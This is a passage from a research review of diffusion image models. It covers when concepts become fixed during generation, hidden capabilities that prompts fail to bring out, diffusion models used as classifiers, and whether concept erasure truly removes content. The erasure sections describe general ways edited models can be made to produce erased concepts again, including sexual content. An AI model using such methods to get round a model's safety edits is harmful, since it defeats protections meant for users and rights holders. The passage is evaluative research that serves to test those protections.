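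"Fixed" can also mean that chance can no longer change a picture's class. Khilar tested for this by restarting half-made pictures with fresh noise and no text. A portrait could pass that test for "young" and still become old if someone changed the prompt.

### Why removal is harder to interpret

Görgün and colleagues also tried the opposite switch, from "an old person" to "a person", and counted how often the concept stayed. Removal usually stopped working much earlier in the run than insertion did. They did not use removal as their main measure because it was less stable and harder to interpret across concepts and models.

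They give two reasons. First, the run starts with the concept in the prompt, so the model has been building it from the first step. Second, some switches replace one property with another, such as night with morning, while others only drop a word, and the two kinds produce differently shaped curves.

The second reason is the more serious problem, and I think dropping a word isn't really a request for removal at all. An old person still matches "a person", so the person may stay old only because nothing in the new prompt pushes the picture towards youth. Switching from "an old person" to "a young person" would be a fairer test of whether age had become fixed.

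### Reading the layout in the first step

Prompt switching shows when text can still change the result, but not what the network has already computed. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this computation in Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. Using 200,000 prompts, they trained separate sparse autoencoders, each with 5,120 features, on activations from the first, middle and last of 50 steps.

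To label the features, they generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and had vision programs name and outline the objects. A feature got the label "church", for example, if the area where it was active overlapped well enough with the outlines of churches. For 5,000 new prompts, they then used the active features at each position to predict where the thing named by each noun in the prompt would appear in the finished picture.

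In the first step, the predicted areas had an average overlap of about 0.26 with the outlines, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For two shapes of equal size, this means about 41% of each lies inside the other. The denoiser's prediction of the picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. The predicted areas became much better by the middle step and then levelled off, partly because the outlines themselves contained errors.

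A score of 0.26 is only modest evidence that the network contains a plan for this particular picture. Skies are usually at the top and main subjects near the middle, so a map could score above zero without any information about the seed. In Tang and colleagues' test on other pictures, a mask over the whole image scored the equivalent of 0.20. A good control would compare each map with a picture made from the same prompt and a different seed. If the map matched its own picture better, the difference would have to come from information specific to that run.

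Tinaz and colleagues also changed the activations. They strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the picture, weakened them elsewhere, and checked whether the object appeared in that quarter. With ten objects, this worked 80% of the time in the early stage, 35% in the middle and 23% at the end, compared with 25% by chance. The layout was therefore partly readable in the first step but still easy to change.

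The drop after the early stage could be due to the later timing or to a weaker push, because the strength setting was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. But one example suggests that even with the weaker push, the features could still affect what an object was after its position had settled. When the researchers tried to move a large book in the middle stage, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the chosen quarter became a second book.

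### Style gives a different order

Tinaz and colleagues also tried to change the style of the whole picture, using features for cartoons, beaches and paintings. They counted a change as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to words associated with the feature. The success rate was 69% in the early stage, 93% in the middle and 78% at the end. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text swaps the early and final rates.) Early changes mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style.

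This seems to contradict Görgün and colleagues, who found that style has to be added to the prompt early. But their test was harder, because the judge had to accept the picture as, for example, a sketch, whereas an average rise of 0.021 in similarity was enough for the 93%. Their early switches also kept the style in the prompt through the middle steps. Tinaz and colleagues chose the middle-stage features by looking at pictures, then found counterparts for the other stages by comparing word labels, so the middle stage may have had better features.

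Both results can be right, because a picture may still respond to a direct change in the activations after a new prompt can no longer change its style.

### Readable, changeable and visible

To see what a picture looks like partway through, researchers remove all the noise that the denoiser currently predicts:

predicted picture = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · predicted noise) / √a_t

This prediction is roughly an average of the pictures that could still result. If a face could appear in any of several places, the average looks blurry, so a concept can affect the run before anyone can see it.

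The main layout now becomes visible quite early. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) measured how closely the predicted picture matched the prompt at each step. The match rose steeply, then began to level off 11% of the way through for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then, the predicted pictures already showed the main layout. A person's physical traits can still change after they become visible. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, changing the prompt after about 31% of the steps still altered physical traits half the time.

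Style, however, may become visible only after a new prompt can no longer replace it. *Concept Corrector* (2025) shows examples from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in which bodies and birds are recognisable early in the predicted pictures, while Van Gogh's style appears only later. But style is one of the properties that a new prompt must introduce earliest.

The activations often reveal more than the predicted picture. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* found stable outlines of the main objects in the features of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 after 20% to 30% of the run.

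The same 2026 paper reports this for both a U-Net and transformers. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After 6 of 28 steps, the language model could often name details that were blurred or missing in the picture predicted at that step. It beat a vision-language model given the predicted picture, even when that model also had the prompt. Performance fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the activations between pictures, so the answers depended on the particular run.

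Some of this advantage may come from training, since the language model had trained on about 2.5 million questions and answers, while the vision-language model was a general-purpose one. Training a vision-language model on blurred predictions would show how much of the advantage remains.

Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while accuracy on textures, clothing and colours improved substantially later. Yamamoto and colleagues warn that low accuracy at an early step could mean either that the information is absent or that the reader failed to extract it. Results also depend on which part of the network is examined. *DiTailed* found that one part of Qwen-based image-editing models holds a prediction of the final picture even when the noise is near its maximum, while the same part of FLUX models keeps a representation of the input picture.

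A successful reading is evidence that the activations contain information about the finished picture by that step. It doesn't show that the network uses the information, or that the result is fixed. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, such as the one Tinaz and colleagues used, the seed and the prompt determine the whole picture before the first step. Beyond this, the reading shows that the network has put some of the information into a form that another program can use.

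Switching the prompt midway can show that text still affects the outcome, but not when the concept formed. A failed switch shows only that this prompt, at this strength, came too late. If a concept is visible, the denoiser's current prediction includes it, but that prediction can still change. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for diffusion models that write text, separately measuring when information becomes readable, stable and causally important.

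For "old", researchers could measure all three times on the same seeds. They would train a probe to predict age from the activations, ask a judge about the predicted picture at every step, and rerun each seed with "old" added at different steps. Suppose the probe could predict at step 5 that the person would be young, the face became recognisably young at step 12, and adding "old" still worked until step 25. The early activations would then indicate the person's age under the original prompt, but changing the prompt could still change that age for another 20 steps.

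## Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

If a model keeps failing to draw what a prompt describes, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may be a poor way to bring the ability out. In one experiment, small models could draw a combination that was missing from their training pictures about 2,000 training steps before ordinary prompts produced it. In another, Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew two objects in the requested arrangement less than 5% of the time, but it usually chose the right caption for the pictures in which it had succeeded. A failed prompt can therefore understate what a network has learned, though the Stable Diffusion result is weaker evidence of this than it looks. (Developers also remove abilities on purpose, which raises separate problems.)

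### Small blue circles

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models on pictures from a program they had written, so they knew exactly what determined each picture. Every picture is 32 by 32 pixels and shows a red or blue circle, large or small, in a random place. The "prompt" is a short list of numbers for colour and size rather than text, and a small network called the embedding module converts the list into vectors for the denoiser.

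The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model has to combine a colour and a size that never occurred together in training.

Park and colleagues followed the models' progress on a graph they call concept space, which has one axis for each concept. At many points in training, they asked for a small blue circle, had a separate classifier score the colour and size of the results, and plotted the scores. When the sizes differed more clearly than the colours, the path first headed towards small red circles, which were in the training set, and then turned sharply towards small blue ones. The researchers suspected that the model could already combine the two concepts at the turn, even though most of its pictures were still wrong.

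To test this, they took copies of the model from different points in training and asked for a small blue circle in three ways:

- Plain prompt: the usual numbers. Blue was a greyish (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue values, and red was (0.6, 0.4, 0.4).
- Overprompting: the same request with the blue exaggerated, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
- Latent intervention: a change to the vector h that comes out of the embedding module, adding more of the direction for "blue" and removing some of the direction for "large".

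The formula for the latent intervention is:

h' = h + α · h_blue − β · h_large

Plain prompts reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five runs, but failed in others. Overprompting and the latent intervention worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. Someone who tested one of these models at step 7,000 with plain prompts would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't draw a small blue circle.

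The researchers also put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier copies of the model. In some runs, this made plain prompts start working at about the same point in training as the other methods. The denoiser in those runs could apparently already draw the circle while the embedding module was still learning to convey the prompt to it. In other runs the swap didn't help, so this explanation may hold only for some models.

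### Why some concepts take longer

How quickly a model learns a concept depends on what Park and colleagues call its concept signal, which measures how much the picture changes when the concept changes. If z lists the concepts and G is the process that turns them into a picture, the signal for concept i is:

σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|

This matters because training penalises squared errors. In a high-contrast version of the data, red is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), so drawing the wrong colour adds 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 to the squared error at every pixel of the circle. With the greyish colours above, it adds only 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, a sixteenth as much, so getting the colour right reduces the error much less. Park and colleagues found that the further apart the colours were, the fewer training steps a model needed to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles. The same was true of the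 sizes.

The signal also affects which mistake the model makes first. When asked for a small blue circle, the model tends to draw a small red one if size has the stronger signal and a large blue one if colour does.

Incomplete captions can delay learning too. People seldom write "red strawberry", so a model may never learn to separate the colour from the fruit. Park and colleagues imitated this by training on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, with the word "red" deleted from some of the triangles' prompts. As they deleted it more often, the shapes generated for "blue triangle" changed from blue to purple to red. When the word was missing from half of those prompts, overprompting produced blue triangles with 100% accuracy after about 1,000 training steps, while plain prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

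### Tests on photographs of faces

In one of the same paper's two experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the researchers trained a model on smiling men, unsmiling men and unsmiling women, then asked it for smiling women. The path through concept space turned like the one in the circle experiment, but after 2 million training steps the model still had not fully learned the combination.

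In the other experiment, the missing combination was women with hats. Plain prompts mostly produced women without hats for all 2 million steps. Latent interventions produced women with hats, and their success rate rose at around 500,000 steps. This is the closest match to the circle result.

These are small models that draw 64-by-64-pixel faces from a prompt of four numbers. A real text encoder has processed a lot of text about women in hats before the denoiser's training starts, so the denoiser may not face the same problem. Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general have hidden abilities, but their evidence for this in large models is thin. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they only demonstrate that exaggerated prompts can help with unusual combinations.

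### Using the generator as a classifier

Researchers can also test a model without asking it for a picture. They add noise to an existing picture and have the denoiser predict that noise under each of several captions. They take the caption with the smallest average error as the model's answer. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) introduced this method, called a diffusion classifier, at about the same time. It needs no further training and no added classification layer (*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, 2026).

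The method follows from Bayes' rule. For a picture x and a caption c:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / (the sum of p(x | c') · p(c') over all the captions c')

If all the captions are equally likely beforehand, the most probable one is the one with the largest p(x | c). A diffusion model doesn't give this number directly, because a picture can result from any of countless noisy paths and one would have to add them all up. But it does give a lower bound. The model treats each denoising step as a bell curve centred on its own prediction, and the logarithm of a bell curve falls with the squared distance from the centre. At each step that distance comes down to the error in the predicted noise. Leaving out a small term for the last step, this gives:

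log p(x | c) ≥ constant − Σ_t w_t · average of ‖noise − predicted noise(x_t, t, c)‖²

The constant is the same for every caption. Li and colleagues set every weight w_t to 1, which leaves the squared error used in training, so the caption with the smallest average error has the highest score. That caption may not be the most probable one, because the bound may be tighter for some captions than for others and the equal weights change the bound slightly.

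Suppose the picture shows a dog to the left of a cat. These are invented errors for two captions:

| Noise added | "A dog left of a cat" | "A dog right of a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 0.412 | 0.411 |
| Medium, first draw | 0.135 | 0.142 |
| Medium, second draw | 0.158 | 0.164 |
| A lot | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Average | 0.1815 | 0.1848 |

The program chooses "left" by a margin of 0.0033, although the errors in each column range over almost 0.4. The comparison works only because both captions are tested with the same noise. If the program had tested "left" only on the second medium draw and "right" only on the first, it would have compared 0.158 with 0.142 and chosen wrongly. Clark and Jaini found that sharing the noise cut the number of samples they needed by a factor of about 100. The method is still slow. Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet picture with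 a thousand possible labels.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 was not trained as a classifier, but in tests it gave the right ImageNet label 61.4% of the time. A small CLIP model scored 58.2%, and a large model from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 76.8%.

Diffusion classifiers did worse on relations. Li and colleagues tested one on Winoground, which pairs captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as a person sitting while a dog stands and the reverse. When the captions differed in this kind of relation, the classifier matched both to their pictures 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Clark and Jaini used computer-generated scenes with two objects. When the captions gave the positions of both objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 chose correctly 49% to 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Imagen was correct 69% to 74% of the time, but fell to about chance when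 the caption gave the position of only one object.

### Relations that a model recognises but draws badly

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) compared drawing and recognition in the same three models. Each model drew 400 pictures from prompts such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear". Three people checked the pictures, and a picture counted as correct only if all three approved. Each model then chose between four captions for its own pictures, with "left of", "right of", "above" or "below", so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

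| Model | Correct pictures out of 400 | Right caption for the correct pictures | Original prompt chosen for all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 67% | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 19 | 84% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 113 | 89% | 72% |

Stable Diffusion 2.0 seems to recognise relations between objects far better than it draws them, but its 84% accuracy at recognising them comes from only 19 pictures. Fifteen of these show one object above or below another. The other four show objects side by side, and the model got two of those right.

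The last column is a bigger problem. Only 19 of the 400 pictures passed the check, yet the model chose the original prompt for 63% of all 400, which implies that it did so for about 62% of the pictures that failed. Many of those pictures don't show the relation in the prompt, so the model must have matched them to it by something else. A picture that a model draws from a caption tends to be likely under that caption, however the model interprets the words. If a model took "left of" to mean a darker background, it would easily find the original prompt without recognising any relation.

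Jeong and colleagues argue that the models don't simply recover the prompt, because they do better on the correct pictures. This is fairly convincing for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which chose the original prompt for 89% of its correct pictures and about 65% of the others, so the relation itself probably contributes. Stable Diffusion 2.0 had only 19 correct pictures, so the difference there could partly be luck.

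Mirroring the pictures would be a good test of whether a model recognises the spatial relation. If a model drew a parking meter to the left of a teddy bear, flipping the picture makes "right of" the correct caption but doesn't change other features, such as how dark the background is. A model that recognised the relation would change its answer, while one that relied on other traces of the prompt would mostly keep it.

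Even if the recognition is real, the model may not have an unused ability to draw relations. Suppose that when a model is asked for a dog left of a cat, it draws that arrangement 30% of the time, the reverse 25% of the time, and otherwise leaves out one of the animals. When it is asked for a dog right of a cat, the two percentages swap. If the prompts have no other effect, every picture with the dog on the left is slightly more likely under "left" than under "right". A classifier that used the exact probabilities would therefore always choose correctly, even though the model draws the requested arrangement only 30% of the time. Both results would depend on the same weak preference and differ only because of how they are scored.

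Some of the failures in drawing may also have little to do with relations. When the prompt asked only for two objects, with no arrangement, Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew both correctly in 129 of 396 pictures, so many of its failures with "left of" may have been pictures with an object missing.

### Pictures from other sources

If Stable Diffusion 2.0 recognises relations, it should also recognise them in images it didn't generate. On the 113 correct images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stable Diffusion 2.0 chose the right relation 34% of the time according to one of the paper's tables and 47% according to another. On the two parts of What's Up, a benchmark of photographs with four captions each, it scored 27% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

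Jeong and colleagues attribute drops like this to differences in style, since Stable Diffusion 3 Medium tends to draw glossy, centred objects. But Stable Diffusion 2.0 still classified single objects in that model's pictures correctly 99% of the time. For style alone to explain the drop, an unfamiliar style would have to hurt performance on relations much more than on objects. The drop would also be expected if Stable Diffusion 2.0's good scores on its own pictures came mainly from traces of the prompt.

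There is stronger evidence that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium recognises relations. It scored 44% on the relation questions in VisMin, a benchmark where the model has to match two captions to two similar pictures. Guessing would give 25%, and five CLIP models scored 8% or 9%. The result can't be explained by traces of the model's own prompts. But this model also draws relations best, so the strongest evidence for a hidden ability comes from the model in which ordinary prompts already bring out the most.

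### The effect of the noise level

The answer also depends on how much noise the program adds. Li and colleagues got their best results on pictures of pets at a middle noise level. To illustrate why, Jeong and colleagues added noise to a picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear, then had Stable Diffusion 3 Medium remove it under a right and a wrong caption. With a noise weight of 0.1, the picture came back nearly the same under both captions. At 0.96, the captions had a large effect, but little of the original was left. The captions changed the picture while keeping its structure only between about 0.73 and 0.93. An average over all noise levels therefore includes many comparisons that give little information about the caption.

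The choice of noise level particularly affects Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. When it classified pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0, more than half of the noise levels gave an accuracy of zero when used alone. Jeong and colleagues therefore used labelled examples, 5% of each benchmark, to learn how much weight to give each noise level. The model's accuracy rose from 63% to 98% on a test of matching colours to objects, and from 30% to 42% on one part of What's Up. They measured these gains on pictures that were not used to learn the weights, so the model must already have computed differences that were hidden by the plain average.

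Their most dramatic result is less reliable. On relations in the other two models' pictures, new weights raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 33% to 95%. But there were only 25 correct pictures of this kind, and the researchers fitted 100 weights to the same pictures they used for scoring. The high score could therefore come from the fitting and may reveal little about the model. The researchers present it as an upper bound.

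### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The diffusion classifier adds up errors over the whole picture, so a caption can score best by describing a large area well. Clark and Jaini noticed that when a scene contained a small yellow sphere and a large grey object, Imagen often scored "a gray sphere" above "a yellow sphere". Their explanation is that information about the colour of a large region helps the denoiser, even when the caption gives that colour to the wrong object.

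In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested whether Stable Diffusion 2 could match colours to the right items in pictures of two fruits or vegetables. When the items had their natural colours, the model gave the correct colour 21% of the time and the other item's colour 64% of the time. In a picture of a strawberry and a banana, for example, the word "strawberry" already implies red, so adding "yellow" can help to account for the banana. When the colours were unnatural, the model was correct 62% of the time. The OpenCLIP model that shares its text encoder did worse with natural colours, at 11%, and about the same with unnatural ones.

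On other tests, the diffusion classifier was more easily misled than OpenCLIP. It relied more on the largest object and on the order of words in the caption, and its accuracy fell much further when the researchers changed the background. According to *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, a method called MDC is meant to reduce this problem by using attention maps to give more weight to errors on the object in question. Shortcuts may not be inevitable, since *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about diffusion models trained from scratch on class labels.

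In one example, Fathi and colleagues had the model reconstruct a picture of a table and a round clock with the prompt "a square table and another object". Square shapes appeared on the clock, while the table hardly changed. Scoring captions would not reveal a hidden ability here, because the model attaches "square" to the wrong object in both recognition and drawing.

### Whether an intervention supplies the ability

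One objection is that these methods create the abilities they are meant to reveal. A program that recoloured every finished circle blue would also produce small blue circles, but this would not show that the diffusion model could make them. Park and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some way of prompting it produces the right pictures. This is close to what cognitive scientists call competence, as distinct from performance, but the definition needs a limit on what counts as prompting.

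Their circle experiment holds up fairly well against this objection. The interventions only strengthen what is already in the plain prompt. They failed on copies of the model from before about step 6,000, whereas a recolouring program would have worked on every copy. Guidance, which also strengthens the prompt, became effective only after the turn in concept space. Something in the model must therefore have changed around that point.

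The exact size of the gap is less certain. Park and colleagues report the best result from five strengths of overprompting, one of which was the plain prompt, so the comparison favored overprompting. They also tried 16 combinations of α and β for the latent intervention. Choosing the best setting could make success appear somewhat earlier, but it can't explain why the same choice didn't help before the turn.

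The model may also have only partly learned the ability. At step 7,000, the plain prompt might already have shifted the circle's colour towards blue, but not far enough for the classifier to label it blue. Exaggerating the request would then shift the colour far enough. The model would still have learned something that plain prompts failed to show, but "hidden capability" would overstate a weak response to colour. Measuring the circles' colour at each step and prompt strength would show whether this happened.

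The objection is much stronger when the intervention is trained on labelled examples. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) describes a classifier trained to recognise spatial relations from a diffusion model's internal representations. During generation, the classifier's gradients steer the picture towards the requested arrangement. The resulting pictures show that the model can render a dog to the right of a teddy bear, but the link between "right of" and that layout may come from the classifier rather than the diffusion model.

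The network design probably does not prevent models from learning that link. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained diffusion transformers from scratch on pictures of two objects, and all of them learned to draw the requested relations almost perfectly. In models given random text vectors, one attention head read the relation and another read the objects' properties, whereas with the T5 text encoder, the denoiser read both from a single token. These results do not show that Stable Diffusion learned relations from ordinary captions.

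Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a control model on the same pictures, with "left" and "right" assigned at random in the captions. This model would learn to draw dogs and teddy bears side by side but could not learn which word goes with which arrangement. They could then train a steering classifier for it in the same way, using correct labels. If, with steering, the control model placed the dog correctly as often as the ordinary model did, the classifier would be supplying the relation. If it did much worse, the ordinary model must have learned something about "left" and "right" that prompts alone did not bring out.

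## Erased concepts: testing whether a model has forgotten

In concept erasure, developers edit a trained model so that it no longer draws a particular thing, such as an artist's style or sexual content. One edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 cut the share of pictures that showed the named concept to 4.4%. But when the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest, the concept appeared in 62.1% of the pictures. The edited model had evidently kept some of what it needs to draw the concept. It's harder to say how much, because the original model's steps had already put part of the concept into the picture.

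Erasure is a useful test case because the original model still exists. When an ordinary model fails to generate something, it may never have learned how. But if a model has been edited to erase churches, researchers know it could generate them before the edit. They also know which weights changed, and they can run both versions with the same prompt and seed.

None of the studies below had a baseline for a model that never learned the concept, such as a copy of Stable Diffusion trained on the same pictures with every church removed. Training one would be expensive. Such a model would not score zero on every test, because it would have learned stone walls, arched windows and towers from other buildings. It could probably fill in a missing part of a church's front well enough for a classifier to label the picture a church.

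### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt guides the image, so the word "church" now produces something else, but the model can still draw churches. In destruction, the edit makes the model unlikely, and perhaps unable, to draw churches whatever the prompt.

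Bayes' rule gives one way to express the difference:

p(picture | "church") is proportional to p(picture) · p("church" | picture)

Avoidance changes the second factor, how well the picture matches the word. Destruction lowers the first factor for any picture that contains a church. Either change would make churches disappear when someone types "a photo of a church". If the model is led towards a church by something other than the word, the church should reappear only if the concept was avoided rather than destroyed.

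The first factor corresponds to what the denoiser predicts with an empty prompt. A direct test would therefore be to add noise to photographs of churches and compare how well the original and edited denoisers remove it without any text. Lu and colleagues judged finished pictures instead. They applied seven existing erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, including these six:

- UCE uses a formula to calculate new weights for the cross-attention layers.
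- ESD-x retrains the cross-attention layers to steer away from the concept when the prompt names it.
- ESD-u does the same with other parts of the U-Net.
- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.
- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on pictures of the concept, so that the denoiser gets worse at them.

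The concepts were ten objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a French horn, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. An image classifier decided whether an object was present, and CLIP similarity served the same purpose for styles. These are the shares of pictures that showed the erased concept, in per cent:

| Method | Plain prompt | Hole filled in | Original runs first 5 steps | Original runs first 10 steps | Added noise, best of 24 |
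|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 68.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| No erasure | – | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | – |

The methods in the lower rows also do more damage to concepts that were not erased. When Lu and colleagues asked for such concepts, the classifier recognised 75.0% of the pictures after UCE, but only 60.4% after Task Vector, 52.8% after STEREO and 52.2% after gradient ascent. Some of the low scores in the table may therefore occur because the model has become worse at drawing in general. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) distinguishes these effects by separately scoring prompts that name the concept, prompts that only hint at it through related context,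 and prompts for neighbouring concepts.

### Filling a hole in a church

For the masking test, Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture the original model had generated and had each edited model fill it in. The model edited with gradient ascent scored 61.7%, although they report that it filled the square with little or nothing meaningful.

The 225-pixel-wide square hid only 19% of the 512-pixel-wide picture. The classifier processed the whole picture, and a church with a smudge in the middle is still easy to recognise.

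Scoring the pictures with the square left white would have provided a baseline. Without one, the nearest substitute is gradient ascent's score. The original model scored 16.0 points higher than gradient ascent and UCE scored 7.4 points higher, so UCE restored a little less than half as much as the original model did, a much weaker result than 69.1% suggests.

Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to compare the filled square alone with the concept's name, which avoids the problem. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. By this measure, ESD-u put less of the concept into the square than gradient ascent did, even though Lu and colleagues treat ESD-u as avoidance and gradient ascent as closer to destruction. Each method's scores also had a standard deviation of about 3 points. So the masking test doesn't separate the two kinds of erasure very well.

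In their most striking example, the Task Vector model completed a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* after his style had been erased. But most of the painting was still visible, and the model may have memorised this particular picture, since it is so widely reproduced. A less familiar Van Gogh would have been a better test of whether the style survived.

### Finishing what the original model began

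In the partial-generation test, the original model runs for 5 or 10 steps and the edited model then finishes the picture. An unfinished picture can hold information about the final layout before anything in it is recognisable. The erased concept came back more often after 10 steps than after 5. The rate rose from 42.7% to 62.1% for UCE and from 3.2% to 21.2% for STEREO.

The original model's steps can't fully explain the result, though, because the gradient-ascent model started from the same kind of unfinished pictures and produced the concept only 3.2% of the time. UCE's model must have contributed something that the gradient-ascent model did not. General damage to the gradient-ascent model doesn't explain the difference, since it still drew about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably. This is the best evidence in the paper that UCE leaves much of the ability to draw a concept in place.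 The same is true of the two ESD methods, to a lesser degree.

The 3.2% score is weaker evidence that gradient ascent removed the ability. A model trained without pictures of churches would probably turn a half-finished church into some kind of building, and the classifier would label a few of those buildings as churches. Gradient ascent trains the denoiser to make errors specifically on pictures of churches. If the edited model scores lower than a model trained without churches would, it is still treating churches differently from other buildings, so it must have some way of distinguishing them.

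*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) still uses the test, in a version that bypasses the text, to distinguish genuine erasure from surface suppression. It treats a classifier's low confidence in the old concept as a sign of genuine erasure. The same objection applies, since a low score could also come from a model that actively avoids the concept.

### Adding noise and keeping the best picture

In the third test, the edited model receives no picture to work from. The sampler adds some noise back after every step:

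next picture = result of the ordinary step + η · fresh noise

The reasoning is that a model can still generate a concept it has only learned to avoid, and that adding random noise during generation may push it to do so. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues tried 24 combinations of noise settings, used CLIP to select the image most similar to the concept, and counted only that image.

Keeping the best of 24 tries can raise the score considerably on its own. Suppose the classifier reports a church in 1% of single tries, correctly or by mistake. If the tries are independent, there is a 21% chance that it will report a church in at least one of the 24.

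Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, measured the effect of this selection on 67 pairs of a concept and an erasure method. The concept returned in 4% of cases with one try at the default setting and in 39% with the best of 24 tries. Some of the increase may come from the other settings rather than the number of tries.

A 39% rate is still a problem for a company that wants a concept gone, because users can also make 24 pictures and keep the best one. But the figure needs a comparison before it can serve as evidence of what the model has retained. Researchers could run the same 24 tries with the prompt "church" and have CLIP pick the picture most similar to a golf ball. If golf balls turned up nearly as often as churches, the selection would account for most of the 39%.

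Some of the recovery may not have needed extra noise. The standard sampler in these experiments adds no fresh noise between steps. With a common alternative that adds the usual amount, the concept appeared in 16.9% of pictures after UCE and 13.0% after ESD-u. If these figures all come from single tries, the choice of sampler explains most of UCE's rise from 4.4% to 21.9%.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives an erased concept a non-zero chance of returning. The proof assumes that the edited model retains some information about the concept, so it can't be evidence that the model does. Its conclusion is also weak, because random noise can in principle produce almost any image.

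### What appears instead

The two hypotheses also predict different replacement pictures. If an edit destroys the model's knowledge of churches but leaves the steering intact, the model should still be steered towards churches and produce the nearest thing it can draw, so the replacements should resemble one another. If the edit disrupts the steering, they should vary more.

Lu and colleagues applied several erasure methods at increasing strength and used CLIP to track how far the pictures moved from the original concept. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the pictures moved away steadily and often settled on one alternative. The pictures were more varied with the two ESD methods. These results fit the proposed division. The test also has the advantage of giving the model only the concept's name.

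Consistent replacements don't show that a model has forgotten a concept, because avoidance can produce them too, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an edit that redirected "church" to "barn" would make the model draw barns every time but leave its ability to draw churches intact.

They conclude that most existing methods work mainly by avoidance. The partial-generation results support this for UCE and ESD, but STEREO is harder to classify. It kept the concept out when the original model ran for five steps, but the concept appeared in a fifth of the pictures when the original ran for ten. Both hypotheses could also be partly true of the same edit, since changing the weights can both weaken the link from the word and damage the model's knowledge of the concept.

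### Tests that bring the concept with them

Researchers have shown that carefully chosen text inputs can bring back many erased concepts. Other tests give the edited model even more help, which makes it hard to tell whether the concept was still in the model or the test introduced it.

The published version of the study by Lu and colleagues adds a test of this kind. They trained a small classifier to recognise the erased concept in noisy, compressed pictures, then used its gradients to steer the edited model. This improved recovery of the concept, even in models that had resisted other tests. But the classifier had learned from examples what the concept looks like, so it could have supplied the shape of a church while the edited model supplied only stone and sky. Similarly, a classifier trained on spatial relations could supply the meaning of "right of".

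Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, searched for the right starting noise instead. They used inversion, which works backwards from a picture to noise that would generate it, and found noise from which edited models generated high-quality pictures of erased concepts. Stable Diffusion's starting noise is a grid of 16,384 numbers, which has plenty of room for information about one picture. The better the same procedure reproduces things the model never learned, the weaker the evidence that the model remembers the erased concepts.

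### Retraining an edited model

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether brief training could reverse an erasure. They used UCE and ESD to erase ten objects and five artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then retrained the edited models in two ways.

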